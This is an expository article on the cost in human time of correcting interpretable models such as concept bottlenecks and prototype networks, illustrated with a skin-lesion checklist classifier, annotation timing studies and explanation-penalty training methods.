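# Reducing the human effort needed to correct interpretable models

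## Interpretable models and how people correct them

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose predictions come with reasons a person can understand. These reasons may be regions of an image, named attributes, examples from the training data or explicit rules. Some models produce the reasons while computing the prediction. For others, a separate method analyses the network after training. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that these post-hoc methods may not accurately capture how the network reaches its output.

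When a model gives reasons for its predictions that a person can read, the person can correct those reasons too. For example, a doctor reviewing a wrong diagnosis can usually identify the error, such as the model missing a particular sign or giving weight to something next to the lesion. This information can be used to fix the model in ways that a label alone cannot, but providing it takes an expert's time.

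Suppose a clinic has a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign" and "suspicious". Dermatologists have a seven-point checklist for the same job. *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists three major signs worth two points each (an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil, irregular vascular structures) and four minor signs worth one point each (irregular pigmentation, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures). A total of three or more prompts further evaluation, often a biopsy. The signs are visible features, such as an atypical pigment network, which *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) describes as an asymmetric grid of lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing.

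### Shortcuts

A network that classifies skin lesions can get the right answer without using the lesion. In a popular public collection of skin images, about half of the benign photographs contain a colourful patch and none of the cancerous ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that a network trained on these images had learned to treat the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. A feature like this, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, is a shortcut. *CAMEO* (2026) describes several more. Clinicians lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy. The dark ring that the lens leaves in the corners of a photograph differs between devices, so it indicates which clinic took the picture.

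Test scores may barely reveal the problem. Rieger and colleagues measured AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) for a network trained on all the images and for one trained without the patch images. Both scored 0.93 on the full test set. On test images without patches, the network trained on all the images scored 0.87 and the other 0.88. That gap is small, but heat maps of the regions behind each prediction clearly showed the reliance on patches. Researchers can also test for a suspected shortcut directly. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes adding four purple dots, resembling a dermatologist's pen marks, to synthetic skin images and measuring how much the model's log-probability of "malignant" changes.

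### Four kinds of model that people correct

**Networks explained by attributions.** An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Some networks have attributions built in. They output a weighted sum of features, with weights computed separately for each input, and these weights serve as the explanation. For an ordinary network, a post-hoc method estimates the scores. On a photograph with a patch, the patch would be highlighted, and a person could reply that this region is irrelevant. An attribution shows which part of the input mattered, but not what about it mattered. If the highlighted region is the lesion itself, the doctor still cannot tell whether the network used its colour or its outline.

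**Concept bottleneck models.** These models first predict human-readable concepts from the input and then predict the label from the concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, the concept detector g turns it into a list of concept values, and the label predictor f turns that list into a label. In the skin classifier, g would detect the seven signs and f would add up the points. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert almost any neural network to this form by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training those neurons to match concept labels that people supplied. They compared three ways of training. In an independent model, f learns from the true concept values. In a sequential model, f learns from the values that g predicts. A joint model trains f and g together, with a parameter λ that sets how much weight the concepts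 get relative to the label.

Predicting concepts first reduced accuracy little, if at all. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the joint bottleneck model had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9% of images, against 17.5% for the standard network. It also gave some protection against shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds at test time, the joint bottleneck model's error was 48%, against 63% for the standard network.

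**Prototype networks.** A prototype is a learned example, or part of one, with which the model compares new inputs. The network encodes the input as a vector z, measures its similarity to each prototype pⱼ, and adds up the similarities with weights:

ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼ · sim(z, pⱼ)

One prototype in the skin classifier might be the bluish haze from a melanoma in the training set, and another might be the corner of a ruler. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, point out that prototype networks and concept bottlenecks both have a layer of concept activations with a layer of weights on top. But the prototypes have no names, so a person must work out what each one stands for. A prototype that activates on a yellow square may respond to the colour, the shape or both.

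**Rule-based and additive models.** An additive model applies a separate function to each input feature and sums the results, f(x) = φ₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_N(x_N), so a person can plot each function and see, for example, how the score rises with lesion diameter. A rule-based model contains logical conditions that the designer writes in advance or the model learns in training. The seven-point checklist has elements of both, because it computes a sum and then applies a threshold. A person corrects these models by changing a curve, a weight or a condition.

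Pipelines built on language models often have the form of a concept bottleneck too. *DermoGPT* (2026), a dermatological language model that accepts images, includes a task in which the model fills in a fixed form with the seven checklist attributes before it writes its description. If a few lines of code then counted the points, the form-filling would be g and the code would be f. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) has a language model answer a fixed graph of concept questions for every training case, then trains a separate small predictor for each question, so that a wrong answer can be traced to one concept. A pipeline is equivalent to a concept bottleneck only if the label depends on the concept answers alone. If a language model writes its diagnosis with the photograph still in its input, a doctor's corrections to the form may not change the diagnosis.

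### Where an error can sit

A lesion with a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks, but nothing else on the checklist, scores 2 + 1 = 3 and should go for further evaluation.

Suppose the concept detector g misses the streaks. The score drops to 2 and the label becomes "benign", although the rule f worked as intended. The fix is to correct the concept value, which a person can do for this image only or by adding the correct value to the data for retraining g. Changing f would be the wrong fix, because lowering the threshold to 2 would label this lesion correctly but also flag every lesion with a single major sign.

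If g gets all seven signs right and the label is still wrong, the fault may be in the rule, f. Wang and colleagues argue that giving every major sign two points and every minor sign one may not reflect how much each sign matters, so they learn the weights from data. Under the fixed points, a melanoma whose only listed sign is an atypical pigment network scores 2 and is labelled benign. The doctor has no concept values to correct, because all of them are right. She could get the right label by marking an absent sign as present, but the explanation would then be false, so the repair has to change f. The rule can also contain shortcuts if the concept list includes something like "ruler present" and f learned from the training data to give it weight.

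A concept may also be missing from the list. Asymmetry, for example, is not among the seven points, although *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* notes that it is the most important factor in the ABCD rule, another checklist for melanoma. If a benign lesion and a melanoma have the same seven values and differ only in asymmetry, every possible f gives them the same label. Changing weights or correcting values cannot separate them, so someone has to add the concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) automates part of this work. In each round, it compares the bottleneck with an unrestricted "teacher" network, examines the cases where the two disagree, and adds the candidate concept that best explains the current failures. Koh and colleagues discuss a cruder remedy, a side channel that carries information from the image straight to the label. This compensates for the missing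 concept, but a person can no longer cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may carry it too.

When the concepts are right but the label is wrong, either the rule or the list of concepts is at fault. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Bontempelli and colleagues propose first checking whether the explanation contains enough good concepts to give the right label, then correcting the weights if it does and the concepts if it doesn't. They also warn that weights are hard to correct in a model that learns its concepts from data. A weight has meaning only in relation to its concept, so an instruction such as "ignore concept 4" becomes outdated once retraining has changed concept 4.

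A person cannot separate these faults as clearly in an ordinary network with an attribution map. The map may show that the region with the streaks contributed nothing, but not whether the network failed to detect the streaks or detected them and gave them no weight.

### How far a correction reaches

Corrections also differ in what they change. An intervention replaces a predicted concept value for one input, and so alters one prediction. In an explanation correction, a person identifies which parts of an explanation are wrong or irrelevant, and retraining with this feedback alters the model's parameters. A global edit changes a rule, weight or prototype directly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an early system that allowed such edits. It sorted e-mail into categories and showed users the words it relied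 on. Users could raise or lower a word's weight themselves instead of looking for training messages that would have the same effect.

The more cases a correction affects, the more the person has to think about. A doctor who corrects the streaks on one photograph only needs to be right about that photograph. If she changes the points for streaks, she changes the score of every lesion that has them, including those that the old rule handled well. If she retrains the model, she cannot know exactly which cases will be affected.

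### The explanatory interactive learning loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, started from active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled examples, typically ones on which the model is uncertain, and asks a person for the labels. The person never finds out what the model's predictions rest on. Teso and Kersting added an explanation to each question and let the person correct that as well. Their algorithm, CAIPI, works like this:

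1. The program fits a model to a small labelled set.
2. It selects one example from the unlabelled pool and predicts the label.
3. It computes an explanation with LIME, a post-hoc method that varies which parts of the input are present, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. The parts with non-zero weights form the explanation.
4. The person sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and gives the correct label or marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
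5. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example with the same label, but with that part randomised or swapped for other content. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples.
6. The program adds the example and its copies to the training set, refits the model and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

What the person does in step 4 depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are right. If both are right, she only has to check them. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the correct label and isn't asked about the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she corrects the explanation. For example, the model might call a benign lesion benign while LIME highlights the coloured patch beside it. Ordinary active learning would store the label "benign" and strengthen the shortcut. In CAIPI,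 the doctor marks the patch, and the method adds copies of the photograph to the training set, still labelled benign but with noise in place of the patch.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on small images of clothing. Each image had a decoy square in one corner, whose shade indicated the label in training but was random at test time. The network reached 48% accuracy without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for every training image. However, a program that knew where the decoys were supplied all the corrections. The only people in the study were 17 students, who answered questions about their trust in a model but did not make any corrections.

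Corrections also steer some models better than others. In another of their tests, two rules fitted all the labels, so only corrections could indicate which one to use. A linear classifier built to rely on few features moved clearly toward the chosen rule, but a similar classifier not built this way hardly changed, because it could keep using both rules.

### Intervening on a single prediction

The basic intervention on a concept bottleneck involves no training. The model computes its concept values, the person replaces one with the true value, and the program runs f again on the changed list. The doctor ticks "irregular streaks", the score goes from 2 to 3, and the label becomes "suspicious".

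Koh and colleagues tried this on the knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting two of them reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. They fixed the order of the concepts in advance on held-out data, so they corrected the same two concepts for every patient. On the bird photographs they chose groups of related concepts at random, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups. In both experiments, a program that looked up the stored concept labels, called an oracle, made the corrections instead of a person. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because a real expert makes mistakes.

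Intervening can also make predictions worse. In a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight, putting in the true values slightly increased the error because neurons with labels such as "bone spur" did not quite represent those concepts. Independent models gained the most when the oracle replaced all the concepts, as expected, since their f had learned from true values, but they did slightly worse than the others when nobody intervened. A clinic therefore has to know before it trains the model whether a doctor will be there to correct it.

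### One case at a time

In their basic form, both procedures require a person to work through individual cases. An intervention corrects only the current case, so if the detector misses streaks on the next photograph for the same reason, the doctor has to tick the same box again. Steinmann and colleagues call this inefficient, and cite earlier findings that people lose focus when they have to repeat the same feedback. Checking all seven signs on a thousand lesions takes seven thousand judgements, and each additional lesion takes seven more.

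Corrections in the explanatory loop last because the model retrains on them, but the person still gets only one example per round, even when thousands share the same fault. Rieger and colleagues' skin images included 19,372 benign ones, about half of them with a patch, so marking every patch by hand would have meant going through well over nine thousand photographs. They avoided this because the patches differ in colour from skin, so a simple program could find them. Irregular streaks are harder for a program to find, so a dermatologist has to mark them.

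## What a correction costs in human time

A dermatologist has to look at a photograph, read the model's explanation and decide whether anything is wrong before she marks irregular streaks. She does this for every case, including those where the explanation is right. Somebody also has to define "irregular", show her how the software works and check her answers. A clinic that plans only for the marking time will run out of expert hours early.

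### A cost formula

The total human time T has five terms:

T = S + A + N·t_look + K·t_fix + Q

N is the number of cases a person inspects, and t_look is the time to inspect one. K is the number of corrections, and t_fix is the time to make one after finding the fault. S is the time spent on set-up, A on training annotators, and Q on quality checks.

Inspection time is easy to overlook because the data doesn't record it. *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 2019) measured it with 100 full-time annotators, who checked masks, which are outlines of objects that a model had drawn on photographs. They could click on up to four regions that the model had wrongly included or left out. Deciding that a mask needed no clicks took about 4 seconds. When a mask needed fixing, the first click came after about 8 seconds and each further click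 took about 3. The annotators accepted only 2.1% of masks without a click, and often corrected tiny details instead. Benenson and colleagues suggest that clicking on any small flaw is easier than judging whether a mask is good enough.

If a share p of the inspected cases needs correcting, then K = pN, and each correction costs

t_look / p + t_fix

before set-up, training and checks. Suppose a person had to check all 19,372 of Rieger and colleagues' benign skin photographs by hand and scribble over the coloured patch in about half of them. Assume 4 seconds for a look and 11 for a scribble, in line with the times measured below. Looking takes 21.5 hours and scribbling about 30, which comes to 19 seconds per correction. If only one photograph in fifty had a patch, the scribbling would shrink to 1.2 hours, but the looking would still take 21.5, and each correction would cost 211 seconds. Corrections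 therefore get more expensive as a fault gets rarer, which is also what happens when a model improves.

A fixed budget of B hours limits the number of cases a person can inspect:

N = (B − S − A − Q) / (t_look + p·t_fix)

If the person in the patch example had 40 hours and spent an assumed 10 of them on set-up, training and checks, they would get through about 11,400 photographs, less than 60% of the total. The same limit applies to every round of an interactive explanation system, because someone has to read each explanation to find out whether it needs correcting. Teso and colleagues note that a handful of explanations can be worth many labels, which would justify spending more time on each. But they also warn that people who don't understand the model may waste their effort on uninformed feedback.

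The other three terms can be large too. Benenson and colleagues wrote more than 150 slides of annotation rules for their 300 object categories. They had shown 30 novices some common but awkward cases without detailed rules, and the novices split almost evenly on questions such as whether the handle is part of the bottle. Dermatologists could disagree in the same way about which streaks are irregular. Writing rules takes about as long for a few cases as for many, so it added little time per mask in that project, which had 2.5 million masks, but it matters much more in a small project. Assuming one second per sign, checking seven signs on a thousand lesions would take under two hours, and two doctors could easily spend longer than that agreeing on definitions.

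Benenson and colleagues found that annotators trained only with written instructions were slow to reach good quality, so they added an automated qualification test. Quality checks also take up annotation time. In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) hid ten test images in every batch of 50, so a fifth of the work produced no new labels. Having three people mark each image improved the resulting model by only 1.1 percentage points, which they judged not worth the extra time. However, their annotators were pointing at everyday objects such as cats and buses, and second opinions may be worth more where experts disagree.

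### Measured times

Bearman and colleagues timed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers looked for objects from 20 classes in photographs, and either clicked on them or drew a free-form scribble over one. The researchers took the times for class labels, boxes and full outlines from earlier papers, so only the click and scribble times come from the same setting.

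Benenson and colleagues collected their clicks in three rounds, several days apart, with the model redrawing the mask after each round. They describe the result as three times faster than outlining an object with a polygon, but they estimated the polygon time from the speed reported for an older dataset, adjusted for larger objects. They did time their own annotators painting masks by hand, which was slower still but gave the most accurate masks.

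In *From colouring-in to pointillism*, Benenson and Ferrari (2022) reduced the task to a single keystroke. A program chooses a point in a photograph, and a person answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a question such as whether the point lies on a pumpkin. Of these tasks, this is the closest to a concept judgement such as "are there irregular streaks?", but it is easier because most people can recognise a pumpkin and the program has already chosen where to look.

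In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) timed four people, two of the researchers and two paid students, on three tasks with 50 film reviews each. One task was to label each review as positive or negative, another was to highlight words that supported a label they were given, and the third was to do both. For three of the four, labelling and highlighting together took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, although they highlighted an average of 5 to 11 phrases per review. Anyone who labels a review has to read it and notice some of the evidence, so the extra work is mainly marking it. All four were faster doing both at once than doing the two tasks separately.

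The remaining annotator took 4.5 times as long with highlighting. This person was the fastest at plain labelling, at 28 seconds per review, so any extra time was large by comparison. The slowest labeller took only 2.4 times as long with highlighting, but that was still twice the fastest labeller's time for the same task. A multiple such as "twice as long as labelling" should therefore appear with the labelling time. These annotators also highlighted reasons from scratch, whereas someone correcting a model's highlights has to read those as well.

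| Task | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an object class is in an image | 1 s | Earlier paper, used by Bearman and colleagues |
| Answer yes or no about one point | about 1 s | Benenson and Ferrari |
| Click on the first object of a class | 2.4 s | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
| Click on each further object of that class | 0.9 s | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
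| Draw a box | 10.2 s | Earlier paper, used by Bearman and colleagues |
| Draw a scribble | 10.9 s | Bearman and colleagues, measured |
| Correct a mask by clicks, three rounds | 34 s | Benenson and colleagues, measured |
| Outline an object | 79 s | Earlier paper, used by Bearman and colleagues |
| Outline a large object | 108 s | Benenson and colleagues, estimated |
| Paint a precise mask of a large object | 136 s | Benenson and colleagues, measured |
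| Label a film review | 28–104 s | Zaidan and colleagues, measured |
| Label it and highlight the reasons | 1.6–4.5 times as long | Zaidan and colleagues, measured |

Newer timings include some medical experts, but very few. Sporring (2026) collects several of these timings in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people correct segmentation models. In one study, a physician outlined 933 hearts on CT scans using RootPainter3D, a program that retrains its model as the person corrects it. The last ten hearts took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. Those ten benefited from all the earlier corrections, so 122 seconds is not the average for the whole project. The timings also exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, and the physician may have spent some of these thinking about a difficult outline.

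Savings also vary with what the person is correcting. In a 2026 study of the XpertLoop system, correcting a model's outlines of kidneys saved up to 90.3% of the time needed to outline them by hand, but the saving for tumours was only up to 48.2%. Each task had one annotator. The estimated saving for tumours was $5.63 per examination, with a 95% interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09, so the study does not establish that the clinic would save money.

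### Pricing the CUB bird dataset

The inspection term grows fastest when a model has many concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that labelling m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. They reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species. It has 11,788 images and 312 concepts, such as the shape of the bill. Judging every concept in every image takes

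11,788 × 312 = 3,677,856 judgements.

At an assumed one second per answer, this takes 1,022 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. At an assumed five seconds, it takes 5,108 hours. Asking three people about each image triples either figure. A sensible form would reduce the number of answers, since many of the 312 concepts are alternatives to one another. For example, a single choice of bill shape answers several. The labels would still not be clean. Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy, missing and subjective annotations among CUB's problems.

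The number of judgements is the number of images multiplied by the number of concepts, which is easy to underestimate when planning a project. A public dataset for the seven-point melanoma checklist has 2,022 images, so checking every image on all seven points takes 14,154 judgements. Even if each judgement took only ten seconds, a dermatologist would need about 39 hours.

For the birds, an expert could describe each species once instead of each photograph. With a reduced list of 112 concepts, that takes

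200 × 112 = 22,400 judgements,

or 6.2 hours at one second each. This is 164 times fewer judgements than before, though some of the reduction comes from the shorter list. Judging the same 112 concepts in every image would take 1,320,256 judgements, so describing species instead of images accounts for a factor of 59. The one-second assumption is also less plausible here, because an ornithologist has to recall how a species usually looks, or check a reference book. At an assumed 30 seconds per judgement, the species descriptions take 187 hours, about half as long as labelling every image at one second per judgement.

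Class-level descriptions lose the differences between individual birds. Males and females of a species can have different plumage, young birds can look unlike adults, and a photograph taken from behind doesn't show the belly. Yet the species description assigns the same belly colour to every photograph. A concept detector trained on those labels has to report a colour even when the belly is hidden, which it can do only by recognising the species from other features. Its "belly colour" output then depends partly on the species rather than on the colour visible in the photograph.

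Giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels also affects later corrections. Suppose the species description lists a red crown, and a user looks at a photograph of a female and changes "red crown" to absent. The user is right about the photograph, but the label predictor learned from data in which every bird of that species was labelled as having a red crown, so the correction may push it towards the wrong species.

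In the skin classifier, the loss would be much worse. Describing two classes by seven signs takes only 14 judgements, but one melanoma may show a blue-whitish veil while another shows irregular streaks. A class-level description would give both the same seven values, so the checklist would only restate the diagnosis. Describing classes is reasonable when their members share the relevant signs. When experts look for differences between individual cases, a person has to label each case or, as Skirzyński and colleagues describe, a language model does so and introduces errors that are hard to measure.

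### Counting clicks is not measuring time

Many experiments on interactive segmentation report effort as a number of clicks. Sporring separates the number of marked locations from the human effort, which is measured in a stated unit such as seconds. The two are interchangeable only if every mark takes the same effort and nothing else takes any. A person who inspects an explanation and changes nothing makes no marks but still spends several seconds.

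In Benenson and colleagues' data, rounds with four clicks took less time on average than rounds with three. They suggest that people quickly use all four clicks on a mask with large, obvious errors, while someone who stops at three has to decide that the fourth is unnecessary. The average time per round also rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds over the three rounds, as the remaining errors got smaller and harder to find. A method that halves the number of clicks could therefore save much less than half the time if it removes the easy ones.

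A count of corrections also leaves out the time people spend waiting for the model to update. Sporring describes a 2003 experiment in which ten users tried two training algorithms in Crayons, a system where people paint on images to train a pixel classifier. One algorithm took longer to update after each correction but generalised better. Users reached the target in under four minutes on average with that algorithm, and in more than ten with the faster-updating one. In Cellpose 2.0, a program for outlining cells, an annotator drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663 when the model started from earlier training and learned during the session. Those counts leave out the time spent checking outlines that the model had drawn correctly.

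Simulated clicks add a further error because people don't click where a program would. The RClicks project fitted a simulator to 475,544 real clicks, and with it segmentation models needed about 5 to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality than with conventional simulated clicks. These figures still count clicks rather than measure the time people spend on them.

The same problem arises when people check concepts. WorkSaved, Skirzyński and colleagues' measure of how much work a bottleneck model takes over, counts every check as equal effort by default, although checks can be weighted differently. A ruler in a photograph is probably quicker to spot than an irregular streak, and a method for choosing which concepts to check can account for such differences if someone has measured them.

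Sporring recommends that experiments log edits, navigation, empty responses and time, as well as marks. An empty response is ambiguous because an unmarked region may be correct, or the person may have overlooked it, been unsure about it or left it for later. The clinic pays for the inspection in every case, but it cannot assume that a region left unmarked has been approved.

### What one action buys

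The kind of mark a person makes affects how much information one action supplies. Godelaine, Zanella and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols*, compared clicks and scribbles on scanned tissue slides. Their method divides a slide into patches, takes an initial prediction for each patch from a model trained on images and text, then spreads a few annotations to similar and neighbouring patches. A click labels five patches (the chosen one and its four neighbours) and a scribble labels up to 15, but each counts as one action.

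For the same number of actions, scribbles matched or beat clicks on most of the four datasets. Godelaine and colleagues attribute this to a scribble crossing a wider range of tissue, while the five patches under a click lie close together. They recommend scribbles as the default. However, a program placed all the marks using finished segmentation masks, so no pathologist took part and there are no measurements of how long marking takes.

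The result could be different per minute. In Bearman and colleagues' experiment, a scribble took 4.5 times as long as a first click. If the same ratio held for pathologists, which is an assumption, they could make four or five clicks in the time one scribble takes. That would be much harder for scribbles to match, because when Godelaine and colleagues raised the number of clicks from one to four per tissue type, the average macro F1, a score that weights every tissue type equally, rose from 63.9% to 71.7%.

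Bearman and colleagues found that scribbles trained better segmentation models than clicks only when annotation time was not held equal. They scored the models by the overlap between predicted and true regions. When they marked every training image, scribbles gave a score of 49.1% and clicks 42.7%. When they allowed each method 60 hours, scribbles covered 6,064 images and reached 40.2%, while clicks covered 9,576 and reached 42.9%. Full masks covered only 883 images in that time and reached 22.1%.

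A project can benefit from adding a few slower annotations to many quick ones. With full masks on 100 images and clicks on the other 10,482, the score rose from 42.7% to 53.1%. By Bearman and colleagues' timings, those 100 masks added about six hours to a job of about 66. The masks taught the model how far objects extend, and the clicks showed it where the objects were.

Godelaine and colleagues also found that it helps to spread the marks over several rounds, placing each new one on an error that remains. With 16 clicks per tissue type, this raised macro F1 by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with correcting the initial errors all at once. It would take more human time for the same number of clicks, because a pathologist would have to inspect the updated slide in each of the 16 rounds, and might wait about 13 seconds per round for the method to process a slide of 10,000 patches.

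The time needed to find a region also affects the choice between clicks and scribbles. Suppose a pathologist spends 20 seconds navigating to each region and then marks it at the speed of Bearman and colleagues' workers. Each click then takes 22.4 seconds in total and covers five patches, while each scribble takes 30.9 seconds and covers up to 15. The scribble takes only 1.4 times as long, so it is probably the better use of her time. If the software takes her straight to each region, most of the navigation time disappears, and several clicks in different places may be worth more than one scribble.

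## Turning a corrected explanation into a training signal

A scribble over the coloured patch beside a benign lesion affects the classifier only once it is used in training. There are two common ways to do this. One penalises the model when its output depends on the marked region. The other adds copies of the photograph to the training set that keep the original label but alter the marked region.

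### Penalising the marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that several later methods adapt. It relies on the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. For a small change δ to the input x,

log ŷ(x + δ) ≈ log ŷ(x) + Σ_d δ_d · ∂ log ŷ/∂x_d

If the gradients in the marked region are zero, small changes there don't change the prediction. So the training procedure should push those gradients towards zero.

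A person's marks form a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues square the marked gradients and add them to the usual training loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the label loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class k. The second is the explanation penalty, and the third keeps the model's parameters θ small. An example without marks has a mask of zeros and contributes only to the label loss, so annotators can add masks a few at a time.

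Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients in irrelevant regions instead of enlarging those in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They penalize these gradients rather than delete the marked features because people's masks may be imprecise.

Developers normally choose a weight like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so this method would favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the label loss became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

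They tested the method on handwritten digits with grey decoy squares like those that Teso and Kersting later added to images of clothing. The network scored 55% when it learned from labels alone. With the squares masked in the training images, it scored 96%, as it did on ordinary digits.

### A four-feature example

Suppose a small skin classifier takes a weighted sum of four features and converts it into a probability p that the lesion is suspicious. For a benign lesion with a patch beside it, the classifier gives p = 0.2. In any two-class model, the gradient in the penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the underlying score. For this lesion, the gradient with respect to each feature is therefore 0.6 times that feature's weight.

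| Feature | Weight | Gradient s | s² | Marked irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | no |
| Irregular streaks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | no |
| Coloured patch | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.81 | yes |
| Ruler | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | yes |

The penalty is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the label loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Setting λ₁ to about 0.25 makes the two terms equal.

Training can reduce the penalty from 0.90 to 0.009 by dividing the gradients for the patch and the ruler by ten, which is what the doctor wants. It can get the same reduction by dividing all four gradients by ten, which also makes the model respond less to the veil and the streaks. The label loss discourages this, because a model that barely responds to its input can't tell lesions apart, but a large λ₁ can outweigh the label loss. The model can also lower the penalty just by becoming less certain, because the factor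 (1 − 2p) shrinks as p approaches 0.5.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, avoid the collapse by dividing by the total. Their method, XIGL, corrects graph neural networks, which take as input a set of nodes joined by edges. Its explanation penalty is

L_e = Σⱼ (1 − eⱼ) sⱼ² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

where eⱼ is 1 if node j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Applied to the skin classifier, this gives 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67. Dividing all four gradients by ten divides the top and the bottom by 100, so the ratio stays at 0.67. Dividing only the patch and ruler gradients reduces it to 0.009 / 0.459 = 0.02. The factor (1 − 2p) cancels too, so becoming less certain no longer helps.

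The ratio also has a weakness. If the gradients for the veil and the streaks grew tenfold while those for the patch and the ruler stayed the same, the ratio would also fall to 0.02. The model would then rely less on the patch relative to the veil and the streaks, but just as much as before in absolute terms.

### Changing the data instead

CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's algorithm, adds counterexamples to the training data instead of changing the loss. In the four-feature model, it would copy the benign case, remove the patch and keep the label. Without the patch's weight of −1.5, the model gives the copy p = 0.53 and classifies it as suspicious. The label loss is 0.75 on the copy, compared with 0.22 on the original, and training can reduce it only by giving the model another basis for classifying the lesion as benign.

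Teso and Kersting explain the effect for a linear classifier that separates the classes with a margin. Take two copies, x̄ and x̄′, that differ only in the marked part. If both lie exactly on the margin, the classifier with weights w gives them the same score, so

w · (x̄ − x̄′) = 0

and the marked part has no influence. A developer could impose that condition directly, and counterexamples approximate it. The approximation improves with more copies. On the clothing images, the gradient penalty reached 85% accuracy, slightly more than CAIPI with one copy per image, but with more copies CAIPI passed it.

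The program adds patch-free copies but keeps the original photographs in the training set. In the skin data, every image with a patch is still benign, so a patch remains good evidence of a benign lesion. Removing this correlation would also require adding images of suspicious lesions with patches pasted beside them.

Counterexamples work with any explanation method and suit models that have no usable gradients, such as random forests. But someone has to choose a replacement for the marked part that doesn't change the correct label. This is easy for a patch on bare skin but harder for a sign inside the lesion, where noise could hide something that matters. The gradient penalty needs no replacement, but it requires a differentiable model and features that a person can sensibly mark one by one. Ross and colleagues note that single pixels and the components of word vectors often don't meet the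 second requirement.

### What feature feedback achieves in theory

Learning theorists have studied a related kind of correction, in which a person names a feature instead of marking a region. In discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues defined in 2018, each round works like this:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label and shows an earlier case with that label as its explanation.
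3. If the label is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and one feature that is true of the new case and false of the earlier one.

For example, the classifier labels a lesion benign because it resembles an earlier benign lesion. The doctor replies that the new lesion is suspicious because it has a blue-whitish veil, which the earlier one lacked.

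The theory concerns how many wrong labels the learner can give in the worst case. The early results assumed that cases fall into m groups, each with one label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. Under those assumptions, the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to m², and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) dropped the assumption about groups. They define a teacher as a rule for labelling cases and a rule for choosing which feature to name for each pair of cases. The learner knows only that its teacher belongs to a given class of teachers. For each class, they define a number, DFFdim, and prove that it equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee. They show that DFFdim is at most R × M for a looser version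 of the group model, in which each of R groups is defined by at most M features and cases outside the groups get a default label. For example, ten kinds of suspicious lesion with up to three signs each would mean at most 30 mistakes.

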